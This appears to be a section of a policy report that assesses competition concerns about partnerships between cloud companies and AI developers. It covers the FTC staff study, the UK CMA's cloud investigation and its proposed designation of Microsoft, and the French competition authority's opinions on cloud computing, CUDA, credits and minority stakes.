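There is better evidence that smaller customers couldn't get enough GPUs, whatever the reason. An employee of one cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". Discounts can encourage hoarding because they make it cheaper to keep an idle server. If a spare server is worth $1 an hour to a developer, it won't reserve one at $2, but it will at 80 cents, even if a start-up would have paid the full $2 to use it.

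In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. FTC staff did not know whether this had changed by the time they published their report.

Neither document establishes that a cloud company deliberately withheld computing power from its partner's rivals. The large customers mentioned in the first document may not have been OpenAI and Anthropic. The employee also called the hoarding a "problem", which suggests it was not the company's strategy. Even a cloud company with no shares in any developer might prefer a few customers with long contracts to many small, short-term ones.

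Skilled engineers are another scarce input, and staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate them in a few firms. Their main examples came from other deals, in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had given senior jobs to the former heads of the AI start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept respectively.

The second concern was the difficulty of switching clouds. Besides spending commitments, staff mentioned fees for moving data out of a cloud and the work of adapting software to different chips, since in 2024 Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds.

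OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff cited a change in OpenAI's public code as a sign that the move was still under way 17 months later. This is weak evidence, because a single code change could have been cleanup after the move. Since the study, OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed large contracts with new suppliers, so switching costs didn't stop them from adding capacity elsewhere. But sending new work to a second cloud is easier than moving existing work out of the first.

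The third concern was access to sensitive information. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop models that may compete with their partners' models, and one company described a risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" the developers' research. Each cloud company also sells access to models from developers outside the partnerships and can observe which ones its customers use. Microsoft's catalogue contained nearly 1,700 models in 2024. At least one cloud company compared the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models and used the comparison to make business decisions.

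Staff presented all three concerns as possibilities. They wrote that their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis and that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally. They hadn't gathered the facts from other companies that they would need to judge the effect on competition. They also said they used "market" in its everyday sense, so the study doesn't define a market as a competition case would require.

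Khan was less cautious than the FTC's staff. In the agency's press release, she said the study shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The staff wrote that the partnerships "could" increase switching costs or affect access, so her statement is a poor substitute for their findings.

In an FTC blog post, the agency's technology office also listed questions for future work, such as how cloud companies share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams, and whether they steer customers towards their own models. The study did not answer these questions, which are central to the critics' case.

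### Where Ferguson and Holyoak agreed and dissented

The five commissioners voted unanimously on 17 January 2025 to let staff publish the report. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman soon afterwards, and Melissa Holyoak each wrote a statement that partly concurred and partly dissented, and each joined the other's. They formally dissented only from Section 5, which contains the three areas to watch.

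Both thought the facts were worth publishing. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand how the partnerships work. Ferguson also described AI as possibly the most significant challenge yet to big technology firms' dominance, and wanted the Commission to make sure those firms didn't control AI developers to weaken that challenge. The AI Now Institute has a similar fear. But Ferguson also warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad.

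Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, found that the evidence left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. Neither commissioner dissented from the section on the partnerships' terms, which includes the finding on circular spending.

Ferguson objected that Section 5 was speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and staff had written that the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak shared these concerns and raised a question for the future about whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might lead to products that restrict free speech.

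Ferguson was right that the study can't support predictions about the industry. But Section 5 contains some of the report's best evidence as well as speculation. It includes staff's quotations from the complaint about hoarding and the document about start-ups that couldn't get GPUs.

The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, went further than either commissioner, dismissing the report in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* as having no disturbing findings. Staff weren't looking for wrongdoing, so the fact that they found none doesn't clear the companies.

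### What the agency has done since

The FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft by November 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Unlike the partnership study, the investigation could lead to a case. Ferguson continued it after the change of administration, according to *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025). Most of the agency's questions to Microsoft were about how it licenses software such as Windows and Office, but about a third concerned AI.

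The FTC was examining Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI, a decision that could mean the market lost a potential competitor. It was also looking into whether the two companies had structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. Nylen and colleagues add that Ferguson backed a filing in January 2025 in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

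In early 2026 the FTC sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that some questions were about Microsoft bundling AI into Windows and Office. The demands gave the FTC a source of evidence that the partnership study had lacked, since rivals can provide information that the partners can't or won't. By February the FTC had not decided whether to bring a case, and later in the year Feiner's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* still described one as a possibility.

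The study's influence on enforcement is hard to judge. The Microsoft investigation began before staff published their findings, and it mostly concerns ordinary business software. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, called the study's significance uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on American AI dominance seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

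On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry is about dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), so it isn't a follow-up to the partnership study. Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that it also covers METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

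### The AI Now Institute's claims compared

The AI Now Institute had to rely on public information for its account of these partnerships. FTC staff also used public information, especially for the sums of money, so agreement between the two accounts on those points adds little evidence. The internal documents provide a more independent check.

| AI Now Institute's claim | FTC staff's evidence | Result |
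|---|---|---|
| Large AI labs get computing at deep discounts | Some discounts were well above certain advertised ones | Supported, but no comparison with other large customers |
| Microsoft received cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's revenue | All three partnerships included required cloud spending, and more than one shared revenue | Supported, and not only for Microsoft |
| Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's intellectual property | Cloud companies had access to core technology in more than one partnership | Supported |
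| Developers need a deal with a large technology company | Cloud partners were by far the largest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic | Supported for these two in 2024, untested for others |
| Cloud companies and developers depend on each other | Cloud companies used their partners' models, know-how and plans to catch up | Supported, but staff did not measure which side depends more |
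| Cloud companies decide who gets to build AI | Some start-ups couldn't get GPUs in 2023 | Not established |

The claim that AI developers need a partnership with a cloud provider is hard to test. At least one company believed that only a small number of developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power. But that company was itself a partner, and a cloud provider would naturally believe that developers need it. To test the claim, FTC staff would have needed to study developers that tried to manage without such a deal.

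The evidence for mutual dependence is more surprising because it comes from the cloud companies, which the institute usually describes as dominant. One cloud company wrote that it risked missing the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more confident in 2023, saying that Microsoft had the rights, staff, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Both statements can be true, because a cloud company may need its partner badly at first but much less after learning from it.

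Testing the claim about who gets to build AI would require different records, showing which developers asked each cloud company for capacity, what price it quoted and whom it turned away. If cloud companies refused their partners' rivals more often than similar customers that posed no threat, the institute would have strong evidence for its most serious charge. The FTC can request those records under Section 6(b), but it sent its 2024 orders to only five companies and did not request the records systematically.

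## The UK Competition and Markets Authority's findings on cloud and AI

Unlike the FTC's staff, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defined the markets it was studying. After investigating cloud services for almost two years, it concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well and that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had significant market power. The critics were therefore right about much of the cloud business. But most of the CMA's evidence came from ordinary business computing, and it found that AI had not yet changed competition much.

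### How a market investigation works

A market investigation lets the CMA examine a whole market without accusing any company of breaking the law. Another regulator can refer a market to the CMA if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that something in that market harms competition. Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market in October 2023 after a year-long study. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* raised concerns about technical barriers and discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* reports that Ofcom was also concerned about fees for moving data and Microsoft's software licences.

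Four members of the CMA's independent panel then ran the inquiry. They had to decide whether any feature of the market, alone or combined with others, prevents, restricts or distorts competition in the UK, which is legally called an adverse effect on competition (AEC). A feature can be part of the market's structure, such as a small number of sellers, or something that sellers or customers do. To find an AEC, the panel has to think one more likely than not, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. It compares the market with a realistic, well-functioning version of itself, not a textbook ideal.

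A finding of an adverse effect on competition (AEC) means the panel has formally concluded that competition is being harmed, but not that any company broke the law. The panel can then order companies to change their terms or sell businesses, or recommend that others act. It can't fine a company for causing the harm.

### Market shares and switching

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) treats IaaS and platform services (PaaS) as separate markets, each covering the UK and the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The CMA published the 2024 shares as ranges to protect confidential data.

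| Provider | IaaS | PaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Even with all three companies at the bottom of their ranges, IaaS would have an HHI of at least 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, just above the American threshold for high concentration. At the top of the ranges, the index would be at least 3,300. PaaS is less concentrated. Only Microsoft and AWS have more than 10 per cent of it, so its HHI can't exceed 30² + 20² + 5 × 10² = 1,800.

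The worldwide cloud market has an HHI below 1,400, so the European IaaS figures support the critics' case better than the global figures they usually quote. The British figures may support it better still. The CMA's *Appendix E* puts Microsoft and AWS's combined share of British IaaS and PaaS revenue at 60 to 80 per cent, and Google's share again at 5 to 10 per cent.

Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch cloud provider each year. The CMA found some evidence that customers stay because they are happy with their provider, and some that they stay because they are unable to leave. Customers credited the providers with quality and innovation, but many also thought that switching or using several clouds would not be worthwhile.

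The switching rate also leaves out competition for new work, and British cloud spending grew by nearly 30 per cent a year between 2020 and 2024. A company can keep its old systems on AWS and put a new project on Google's cloud. Large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they still usually keep most of their spending with one provider. The CMA also looked at the providers' capacity and their shares of new customers, and expected Microsoft and AWS to keep their lead.

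### Returns on capital

High cloud margins in 2026 could result from a shortage, and margins don't account for how much equipment a company needs to earn its profit. The CMA used return on capital employed, which is operating profit divided by the value of the assets used in the business. It compared this with the cost of capital, the return investors expect from a business with similar risks, which it estimated at 10 to 14 per cent. In a competitive market, returns that stay well above this level should attract new suppliers until prices fall.

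The CMA blacked out its preferred estimates for AWS but published two alternatives in Appendix E.

| AWS's return on capital | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets minus estimated short-term liabilities | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| All assets, with no liabilities subtracted | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

The lower figures are meant to understate the return. Even on those figures, AWS earned $26 on every $100 of assets in 2024, when investors would have expected $10 to $14. Its return has been above 20 per cent every year since 2016, long before the shortage of AI chips. That record is much better evidence of market power than the recent margins.

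Microsoft doesn't calculate an operating profit for its Azure cloud, so the CMA had to estimate one, which makes Microsoft's figures less certain. By that estimate, Azure's return had been above 20 per cent for three years. Microsoft's wider Cloud & Enterprise business earned more than 45 per cent, but it also sells Windows Server and database software, so some of that return probably reflects market power in software. The CMA expected that Microsoft's returns would have been higher in 2023 and 2024 without its AI services.

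Some of AWS's profit may be a reward for succeeding in a risky market. Google's cloud lost money until 2023, and HP, Dell and Rackspace gave up competing in public cloud, according to Computer Weekly. An investor who had backed every contender in 2010 would have earned less than AWS did. But competition should eventually erode such a reward, and in 2024 AWS was still earning about twice the cost of capital.

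The CMA did not estimate how much customers overpay. To give a sense of scale, it calculated that prices 5 per cent above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year:

£10.5 billion − (£10.5 billion ÷ 1.05) = £0.5 billion

Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition* presents this sum as the CMA's estimate of what customers may be overpaying, but the 5 per cent was only an illustration. The CMA found that prices had risen for some services and fallen for others.

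### Egress fees and technical barriers

Cloud providers charge egress fees when customers move data out of their systems. The CMA found that these fees discourage customers from switching providers or using several at once. As a share of cloud spending, the fees are highest for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

The CMA's *Appendix M* compares the one-off cost of moving all of a customer's data with the customer's annual cloud bill. This comparison probably understates the problem. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on cloud services, including £100,000 on one data-heavy application, and moving that application's data would cost £20,000. The fee is 2 per cent of the company's total bill but 20 per cent of the application's annual cost. A company that runs two connected clouds during a long move may pay further fees as data passes between them.

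Google, AWS and Microsoft announced in early 2024 that they would waive data transfer fees for customers moving to another provider. The CMA's *Appendix N* describes such programmes as a response to the EU's Data Act, which limits charges for switching. AWS said more than 90 per cent of its customers never paid to transfer data out, because it gave everyone 100 gigabytes a month for free. The remaining customers could include most of those with large amounts of data. Waiving the fee for a move also does little for a customer that wants to send data between two clouds every day.

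Customers face technical barriers too. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a team may have to rewrite software and learn new skills. Data also take time to travel between clouds, which can slow an application. The CMA's *Appendix O* notes that some customers may not have named egress fees as a deciding factor because other barriers mattered more to them, even if the fees had affected their decisions.

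### Microsoft's software licences

Many businesses rely on Microsoft's Windows Server, an operating system for servers, and SQL Server, a database. They can run these products on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on another company's cloud, but Microsoft sets the price in both cases. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

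Suppose the computing for a task costs every provider £60. Microsoft charges its own customers £30 for the software but charges AWS £40. Microsoft can offer the package for £90, while AWS needs £100 to cover its costs. To match Microsoft's price without making a loss, AWS would have to cut its computing costs by £10.

Economists call this partial foreclosure, because the rivals stay in the market but can't compete as well. Microsoft also refused to license some products to AWS and Google, and customers usually couldn't use licences they already owned on those clouds. Customers used some of the products so much more on Azure that the CMA thought licensing must explain at least part of the difference.

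The licensing evidence supports the AI Now Institute's general argument that large technology companies use their power in one market to strengthen themselves in another. But the companies harmed in this case are Amazon and Google, which the institute also wants to restrain. CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud providers, complained that the CMA had neglected local companies and treated the problem mainly as a dispute between hyperscalers. It also objected that the CMA had left Google out of its proposals for further action.

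### AI's effect on cloud competition

The CMA was not persuaded by some cloud providers' argument that AI was changing how competition worked. If customers were choosing new clouds because of AI, market shares built up over the previous decade would be a poor guide to the future. But the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Microsoft, AWS and Google were earning more from selling access to AI models, though this was still a small part of their business. The customers for AI accelerators were few and mostly AI developers. Accelerators can't replace the ordinary servers that run a company's payroll, so firms that rent out accelerators put little pressure on the price of those servers.

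The CMA's conclusion doesn't support the claim that AI had already strengthened the largest cloud providers' position in the cloud market, but it also weakens one of their main defences. Microsoft responded that the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive" and pointed to rapid changes driven by AI (ShareCompare, 2025). The CMA had already considered that argument and found too little evidence for it.

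The CMA examined how AI affects competition in cloud services. Its investigation was not designed to settle how control of the cloud affects competition in AI, which concerns the AI Now Institute more. The panel did find that Microsoft, AWS and Google were all strong in AI computing and AI services, partly because of their partnerships with developers, and that other cloud providers were much weaker.

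The CMA also expected AI to matter more over time. Since its decision, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed far larger contracts with the cloud companies. A new investigation would probably find that AI has a much larger effect on the cloud market, though that effect might help newcomers as well as the leaders.

### Cloud credits and committed spend

The CMA acknowledged that cloud credits can attract new customers and that smaller providers may be unable to match them, but it concluded that they were not harming competition "at present". It warned that credits could become harmful if their value grew or their scope changed.

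Larger credits are harder for smaller cloud providers to match. If a start-up receives £100,000 of credits and later buys £1 million of services, it gets £1.1 million of services for £1 million. A smaller provider might match that discount of about 9 per cent with lower prices. With £500,000 of credits, the discount would be 33 per cent, and a small provider would have to fund all that free use before the start-up paid it anything. Paying for shares in an AI developer with cloud use is arguably the kind of change in scope the CMA had in mind.

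The CMA also examined committed-spend agreements, which Ofcom had feared would encourage customers to use a single provider. It accepted that they were widespread and could influence where customers placed their workloads, but found that other providers could compete profitably against these agreements.

This depends largely on how much of a customer's demand the commitment covers, which the CMA's *Appendix V* examines for Microsoft and AWS. Suppose a customer needs services with a list price of £100 and pays £90 after a 10 per cent discount. A rival wants to take over £30 worth of these services.

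| List-price spending the customer has committed to | Bill after moving £30 of work | Saving from the move |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | £63 | £27 |
| £90 | £81 | £9 |

With the smaller commitment, the rival can win the work by charging less than £27. With the larger one, the customer still has to pay for £90 of services at the discounted price, so the rival would have to charge less than £9. But the commitment covers a smaller share of the customer's spending as its needs grow. If the customer needs £130 of services the following year, at least £40 of that is open to rivals, and they can compete for all of the customer's spending when the agreement ends.

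The CMA's evidence on discounts is less independent than the evidence for most of its findings. *Appendix U* to its provisional decision builds on an economic analysis that AWS submitted, though the CMA changed some of the methods. The appendix tests AWS's discounts and argues that the results largely apply to Microsoft too.

The conclusion covers agreements "in their current form and application", most of which were with ordinary businesses. It may not cover Anthropic's much larger contracts with its investors.

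### The foundation-model reviews

The CMA had examined AI itself in an earlier project on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The project's first report, in September 2023, set out how the market might develop well or badly, and proposed principles such as access to key inputs, a diversity of business models and real choice for customers. It did not accuse any company of harming competition.

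By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. It had identified more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies controlling key inputs could restrict access to them, that established firms could use their hold on customers to limit choice, and that partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power. These concerns are very similar to the AI Now Institute's.

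A count of partnerships doesn't measure control, because a small investment counts the same as Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. The CMA's technical report also contained some evidence against the critics' view. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the report described new model designs that need less memory and computing power, which might help smaller developers manage without a big cloud partner. Even so, the CMA considered computing power a possible priority for its new digital powers.

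### The merger tests and their outcomes

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if one company gains enough influence over the other. British law recognises three levels: material influence over the other company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger. Material influence is a fairly low bar, since a company can have it with a minority of the shares if it also has board seats or important commercial agreements.

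The deal must also be large enough in Britain. At the time of most of these reviews, the target needed more than £70 million of British turnover, or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product or service, with the deal increasing their share. The CMA would consider whether a deal had a realistic prospect of substantially lessening competition only if it passed these tests.

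Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models* lists four deals that the CMA was considering in spring 2024. The CMA later added Google's partnership with Anthropic.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | No review, May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | The deal was a merger but posed no realistic threat to competition |
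| Amazon and Anthropic | No review, September 2024 | The deal failed both size tests |
| Google and Anthropic | No review, November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No review, March 2025 | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

The CMA assessed the effect on competition only in the Inflection decision. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA decided that this could still count as a merger, which makes it harder for companies to avoid a review by hiring a team instead of buying the business. But Inflection's chatbot had few British users, so losing it as a competitor had little effect on competition.

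The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late to review the 2019 deal, since the CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. In January 2025 OpenAI became freer to use other companies' computing, which weakened the case for control. Joel Bamford, the CMA's director for mergers, said the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

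The result for Amazon might be different today. Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, so even if only 1 per cent of that came from Britain, its UK turnover would exceed the threshold, which is now £100 million. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which it did not need to decide in 2024.

### Voluntary commitments and the Microsoft investigation

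In its provisional report, *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), the CMA's cloud panel was inclined to reject options including structural remedies and utility-style regulation. The AI Now Institute's proposal to separate cloud companies from model development is a structural remedy. The panel could have ordered remedies itself, but in its final decision it asked the CMA's board to give priority to investigating whether Microsoft and AWS have "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services.

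SMS is part of a digital markets law that took effect in 2025. The CMA can designate a company if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then write rules for that company and revise them as the market changes. The panel thought this flexibility would suit the cloud market better than a fixed order.

The board did not follow the recommendation. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary changes from the two companies and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. The panel had found three adverse effects on competition (AECs), and the results so far address them very unevenly.

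| Problem found in July 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concentration and barriers to entry | No direct remedy |
| Egress fees and technical barriers | Voluntary changes, with the CMA monitoring progress |
| Microsoft's software licences | Proposed SMS designation for business software |

Under the changes described in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), British customers who switch providers get at least 180 days to move their data for free, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, even if they move only one service. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than the cost of transferring data between them. Microsoft and AWS also agreed to build direct connections between their data centres and Google's.

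Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding, which is true as far as the CMA is concerned. However, both companies agreed to put the new egress terms into British customers' contracts, which should give those customers a legal right to them. The technical promises are weaker because AWS can decide how far to go with some of them, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

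Lawyers disagreed about the board's decision. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* suggests the decision would add to doubts about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough. The law firm Steptoe praised the settlement as pragmatic and questioned the need to investigate Microsoft at all. It argued that cloud has no single monopolist and pointed to companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI elsewhere in the supply chain. But neither a chip designer nor a chatbot can replace the servers a hospital uses on AWS.

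Smaller cloud companies had more to lose from a delay. IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* reports that Mark Boost, chief executive of the British provider Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have a real impact. The CMA later took a milder version of this view, saying in October 2026 that the companies could do more (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it asked developers about two technical obstacles: the systems that control who can use a cloud service, and Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers.

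The CMA had found no material progress on Microsoft's licences by March, which was one reason it opened an investigation into the company's business software in May. By June, 25 organisations had backed giving Microsoft strategic market status, according to Adshead (2026), *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*. The Open Cloud Coalition put the annual cost to the public sector at £60 million, but its members include Google, which would benefit from cheaper Microsoft licences.

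On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned. Ingham (2026) adds in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is looking at how Microsoft bundles its software and whether other AI assistants can compete with Copilot.

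AI is much more important in this case than it was in the cloud decision. An AI assistant is most useful when it can work with a company's documents, email and calendar, and in many offices Microsoft supplies all of these. If Copilot can use them more easily than a rival can, customers may choose it even when the rival has a better model. This is the AI Now Institute's argument about routes to customers.

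Some of the critics' wider aims are outside the CMA's job. In its March paper, the CMA left the government to decide on national technological independence and public support for British suppliers. The CMA can make it easier for a new cloud company to win customers, but it won't try to create one.

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision on Microsoft. If the CMA designates the company, it will still have to consult on any rules before imposing them. Any rules would come more than four years after Ofcom began its study of the cloud market.

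## Market studies by other competition authorities

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2023), raised many of the CMA's concerns about cloud computing in a June 2023 opinion, two years before the CMA reached its decision. It published another opinion, on generative AI, a year later. The European Commission has since gone further than the CMA by bringing Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under its digital markets law. But these authorities' work on AI itself mostly describes harm they expect, and they have established very little.

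### France's cloud opinion

A French opinion resembles a British market study. The authority can examine a sector on its own initiative, point out risks and recommend changes, but it doesn't decide whether any company broke the law.

The French market was highly concentrated. The Autorité de la concurrence found that Amazon received 46 per cent of French revenue from IaaS and platform services in 2021, and Microsoft 17 per cent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 46² + 17² = 2,405, well above the American threshold of 1,800. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also accounted for 80 per cent of the growth in spending on public cloud that year.

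Amazon's lead doesn't seem to have lasted. In the CMA's figures for 2024, Microsoft was roughly level with Amazon in IaaS and ahead in platform services. The comparison is rough because the two authorities covered different countries, but it suggests that the leaders face stronger competition from each other than from other providers.

The French competition authority grouped the risks by the customer's situation: moving to the cloud for the first time, changing provider, or buying from a smaller rival trying to grow. Cloud credits and egress fees could cause problems in all three. According to Mondaq's *French competition authority publishes opinion on cloud computing*, the authority thought existing competition law, contract law and a bill then before parliament could deal with these problems.

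That bill became law in May 2024. It limits cloud credits to one year, bans exclusivity clauses attached to them, and stops providers charging more than cost when customers move data to another cloud. The data transfer rules expire on 12 January 2027 so that the EU's Data Act can replace them. France had binding rules on credits and data transfer fees more than a year before the CMA finished its investigation.

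### Dependence on CUDA

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024) is based on interviews with companies and other regulators, and on a six-week public consultation with responses from about 40 organisations and 10 associations. It quotes most respondents anonymously, so readers often can't tell whether a complaint about a company came from a customer or a competitor.

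Respondents said that ordinary processors couldn't replace GPUs, and one estimated that training would take 1,000 times as long without them. One respondent said that the usual AI programming libraries almost always relied on Nvidia's CUDA software. AMD had a similar system, ROCm, but its use appeared to be "very marginal". The respondent expected the size of CUDA's community to create inertia.

The authority concluded that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models, but said in its summary that it was premature to draw firm conclusions about the relevant markets or any company's market power. Dominance isn't illegal under European law unless the company abuses it.

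The authority reports a concern that CUDA is the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers need. This part of the case about CUDA is weaker than it sounds, because Nvidia wrote CUDA for its own chips, which makes the claim close to true by definition. The more important question is whether developers need Nvidia's chips. The authority notes in its opinion that Google trained Gemini on TPUs, but most other developers could only rent TPUs at the time, so this alternative was little help to them.

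The opinion also relies on France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors that had interviewed about 40 companies. The association warned of potential price fixing, restricted supply, unfair contracts and discrimination. It claimed that Nvidia's preferred partners, such as CoreWeave, could offer GPUs at rates 80 per cent better than general-purpose clouds. The server prices that Saari and Wu cite show a gap of about 65 per cent between neoclouds and hyperscalers. The price difference is therefore real, but Nvidia may not be the cause, because hyperscalers could just be taking a larger margin.

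### Credits for AI start-ups

In 2024 Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 of cloud credits over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups. Amazon offered up to $100,000, and up to $300,000 more to those that used its own accelerators. The Autorité de la concurrence thought providers were intensifying the practices it had criticised in 2023, and that credits of this size might lead start-ups to choose a cloud that didn't suit their long-term needs.

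These sums are large for some start-ups and trivial for others. At the average hyperscaler price of $98 an hour, $350,000 pays for one eight-chip server for about 149 days, which is enough to adapt an existing model or run a small one. One respondent said training a leading model with 70 billion parameters took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks. At the same price, 1,000 GPUs would use up the $350,000 in about 29 hours. Credits can therefore influence where application companies build their products, but they can't explain why a developer like Anthropic depends on its cloud partners.

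The authority's best example of lock-in is a technical restriction. Some clouds offer automated tools for building or adapting a model but never give the customer the finished model, so it can run only on that provider's servers. A customer that wants to leave has to rebuild the model from scratch.

Amazon's extra credits are harder to judge. They encourage a start-up to write software for chips that only Amazon's cloud offered at the time, which makes leaving Amazon more expensive, but they also help a competitor of Nvidia.

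Officials didn't measure how many start-ups stayed with a provider after their credits ran out, so the opinion identifies a plausible risk without showing how often it happens. The CMA later found no harm from credits so far. France's one-year legal limit on credits is a precaution, and it appears to rule out two-year offers like Google's.

### Minority stakes

The French authority called investments by large technology companies "essential to the development of the AI sector", because few others can afford them. But it also saw several ways even a small stake could weaken competition.

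An investor may compete less with an AI developer it partly owns. Suppose it could win a customer from the developer, and that customer would bring either company 10 in profit. An investor with no stake would gain 10, but one that owned 30 per cent of the developer would lose 3 through its shares and gain only 7. If Amazon held 12 per cent of Anthropic, the cap on its stake, the loss would be only 1.2. The authority was also worried that an investor might use its partner's models instead of developing its own. FTC staff later found that executives at one cloud company were reluctant to "double-spend" on both.

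A cloud company that invests in a developer and has access to its business could also see how rivals use the developer's models, including the rivals' prompts and product plans. The danger increases when one investor backs several competing developers, or several large companies back the same one. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Mistral, while Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. These investments differ greatly in scale. Microsoft put €15 million into Mistral, which was worth almost €6 billion a few months later, so Microsoft's financial interest was about 0.25%.

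French and EU merger law applies only if an investor gains "decisive influence" over the other company's strategy, which is a stricter test than the British one of material influence. Officials can consider exclusive supply contracts as well as shares and board seats. A company that fails to report a merger risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of its revenue. Germany's competition authority decided that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI amounted to a merger, but it couldn't review the deal because OpenAI had too little connection with Germany. The European Commission also considered a review but concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

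In 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that when a small acquisition by a dominant company escapes merger review, authorities can still treat it as a possible abuse of dominance. But in September 2024 the court ruled that the Commission cannot accept merger referrals from countries that have no power to review the deal themselves.

French officials complained most about missing information. In 2014 the Commission proposed that companies report stakes of around 20 per cent in competitors or suppliers, and stakes of 5 to 20 per cent if they came with rights such as a board seat or access to sensitive information. It later shelved the plan. Amazon's and Google's early stakes in Anthropic would probably have fallen into the lower range, so authorities might have seen the terms years before Anthropic published its prospectus.

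### Entry by new developers

France's 2024 opinion contains mixed evidence on entry. The authority called the barriers high and put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $78 million. That is about twice Cottier and colleagues' preferred estimate, as one would expect from a figure based on cloud rental prices. But funding for generative AI rose from about $4 billion in 2022 to more than $22 billion in 2023, and over 70 per cent of it went to developers of foundation models. Mistral released its first model within months of its founding and had 22 employees at the end of 2023.

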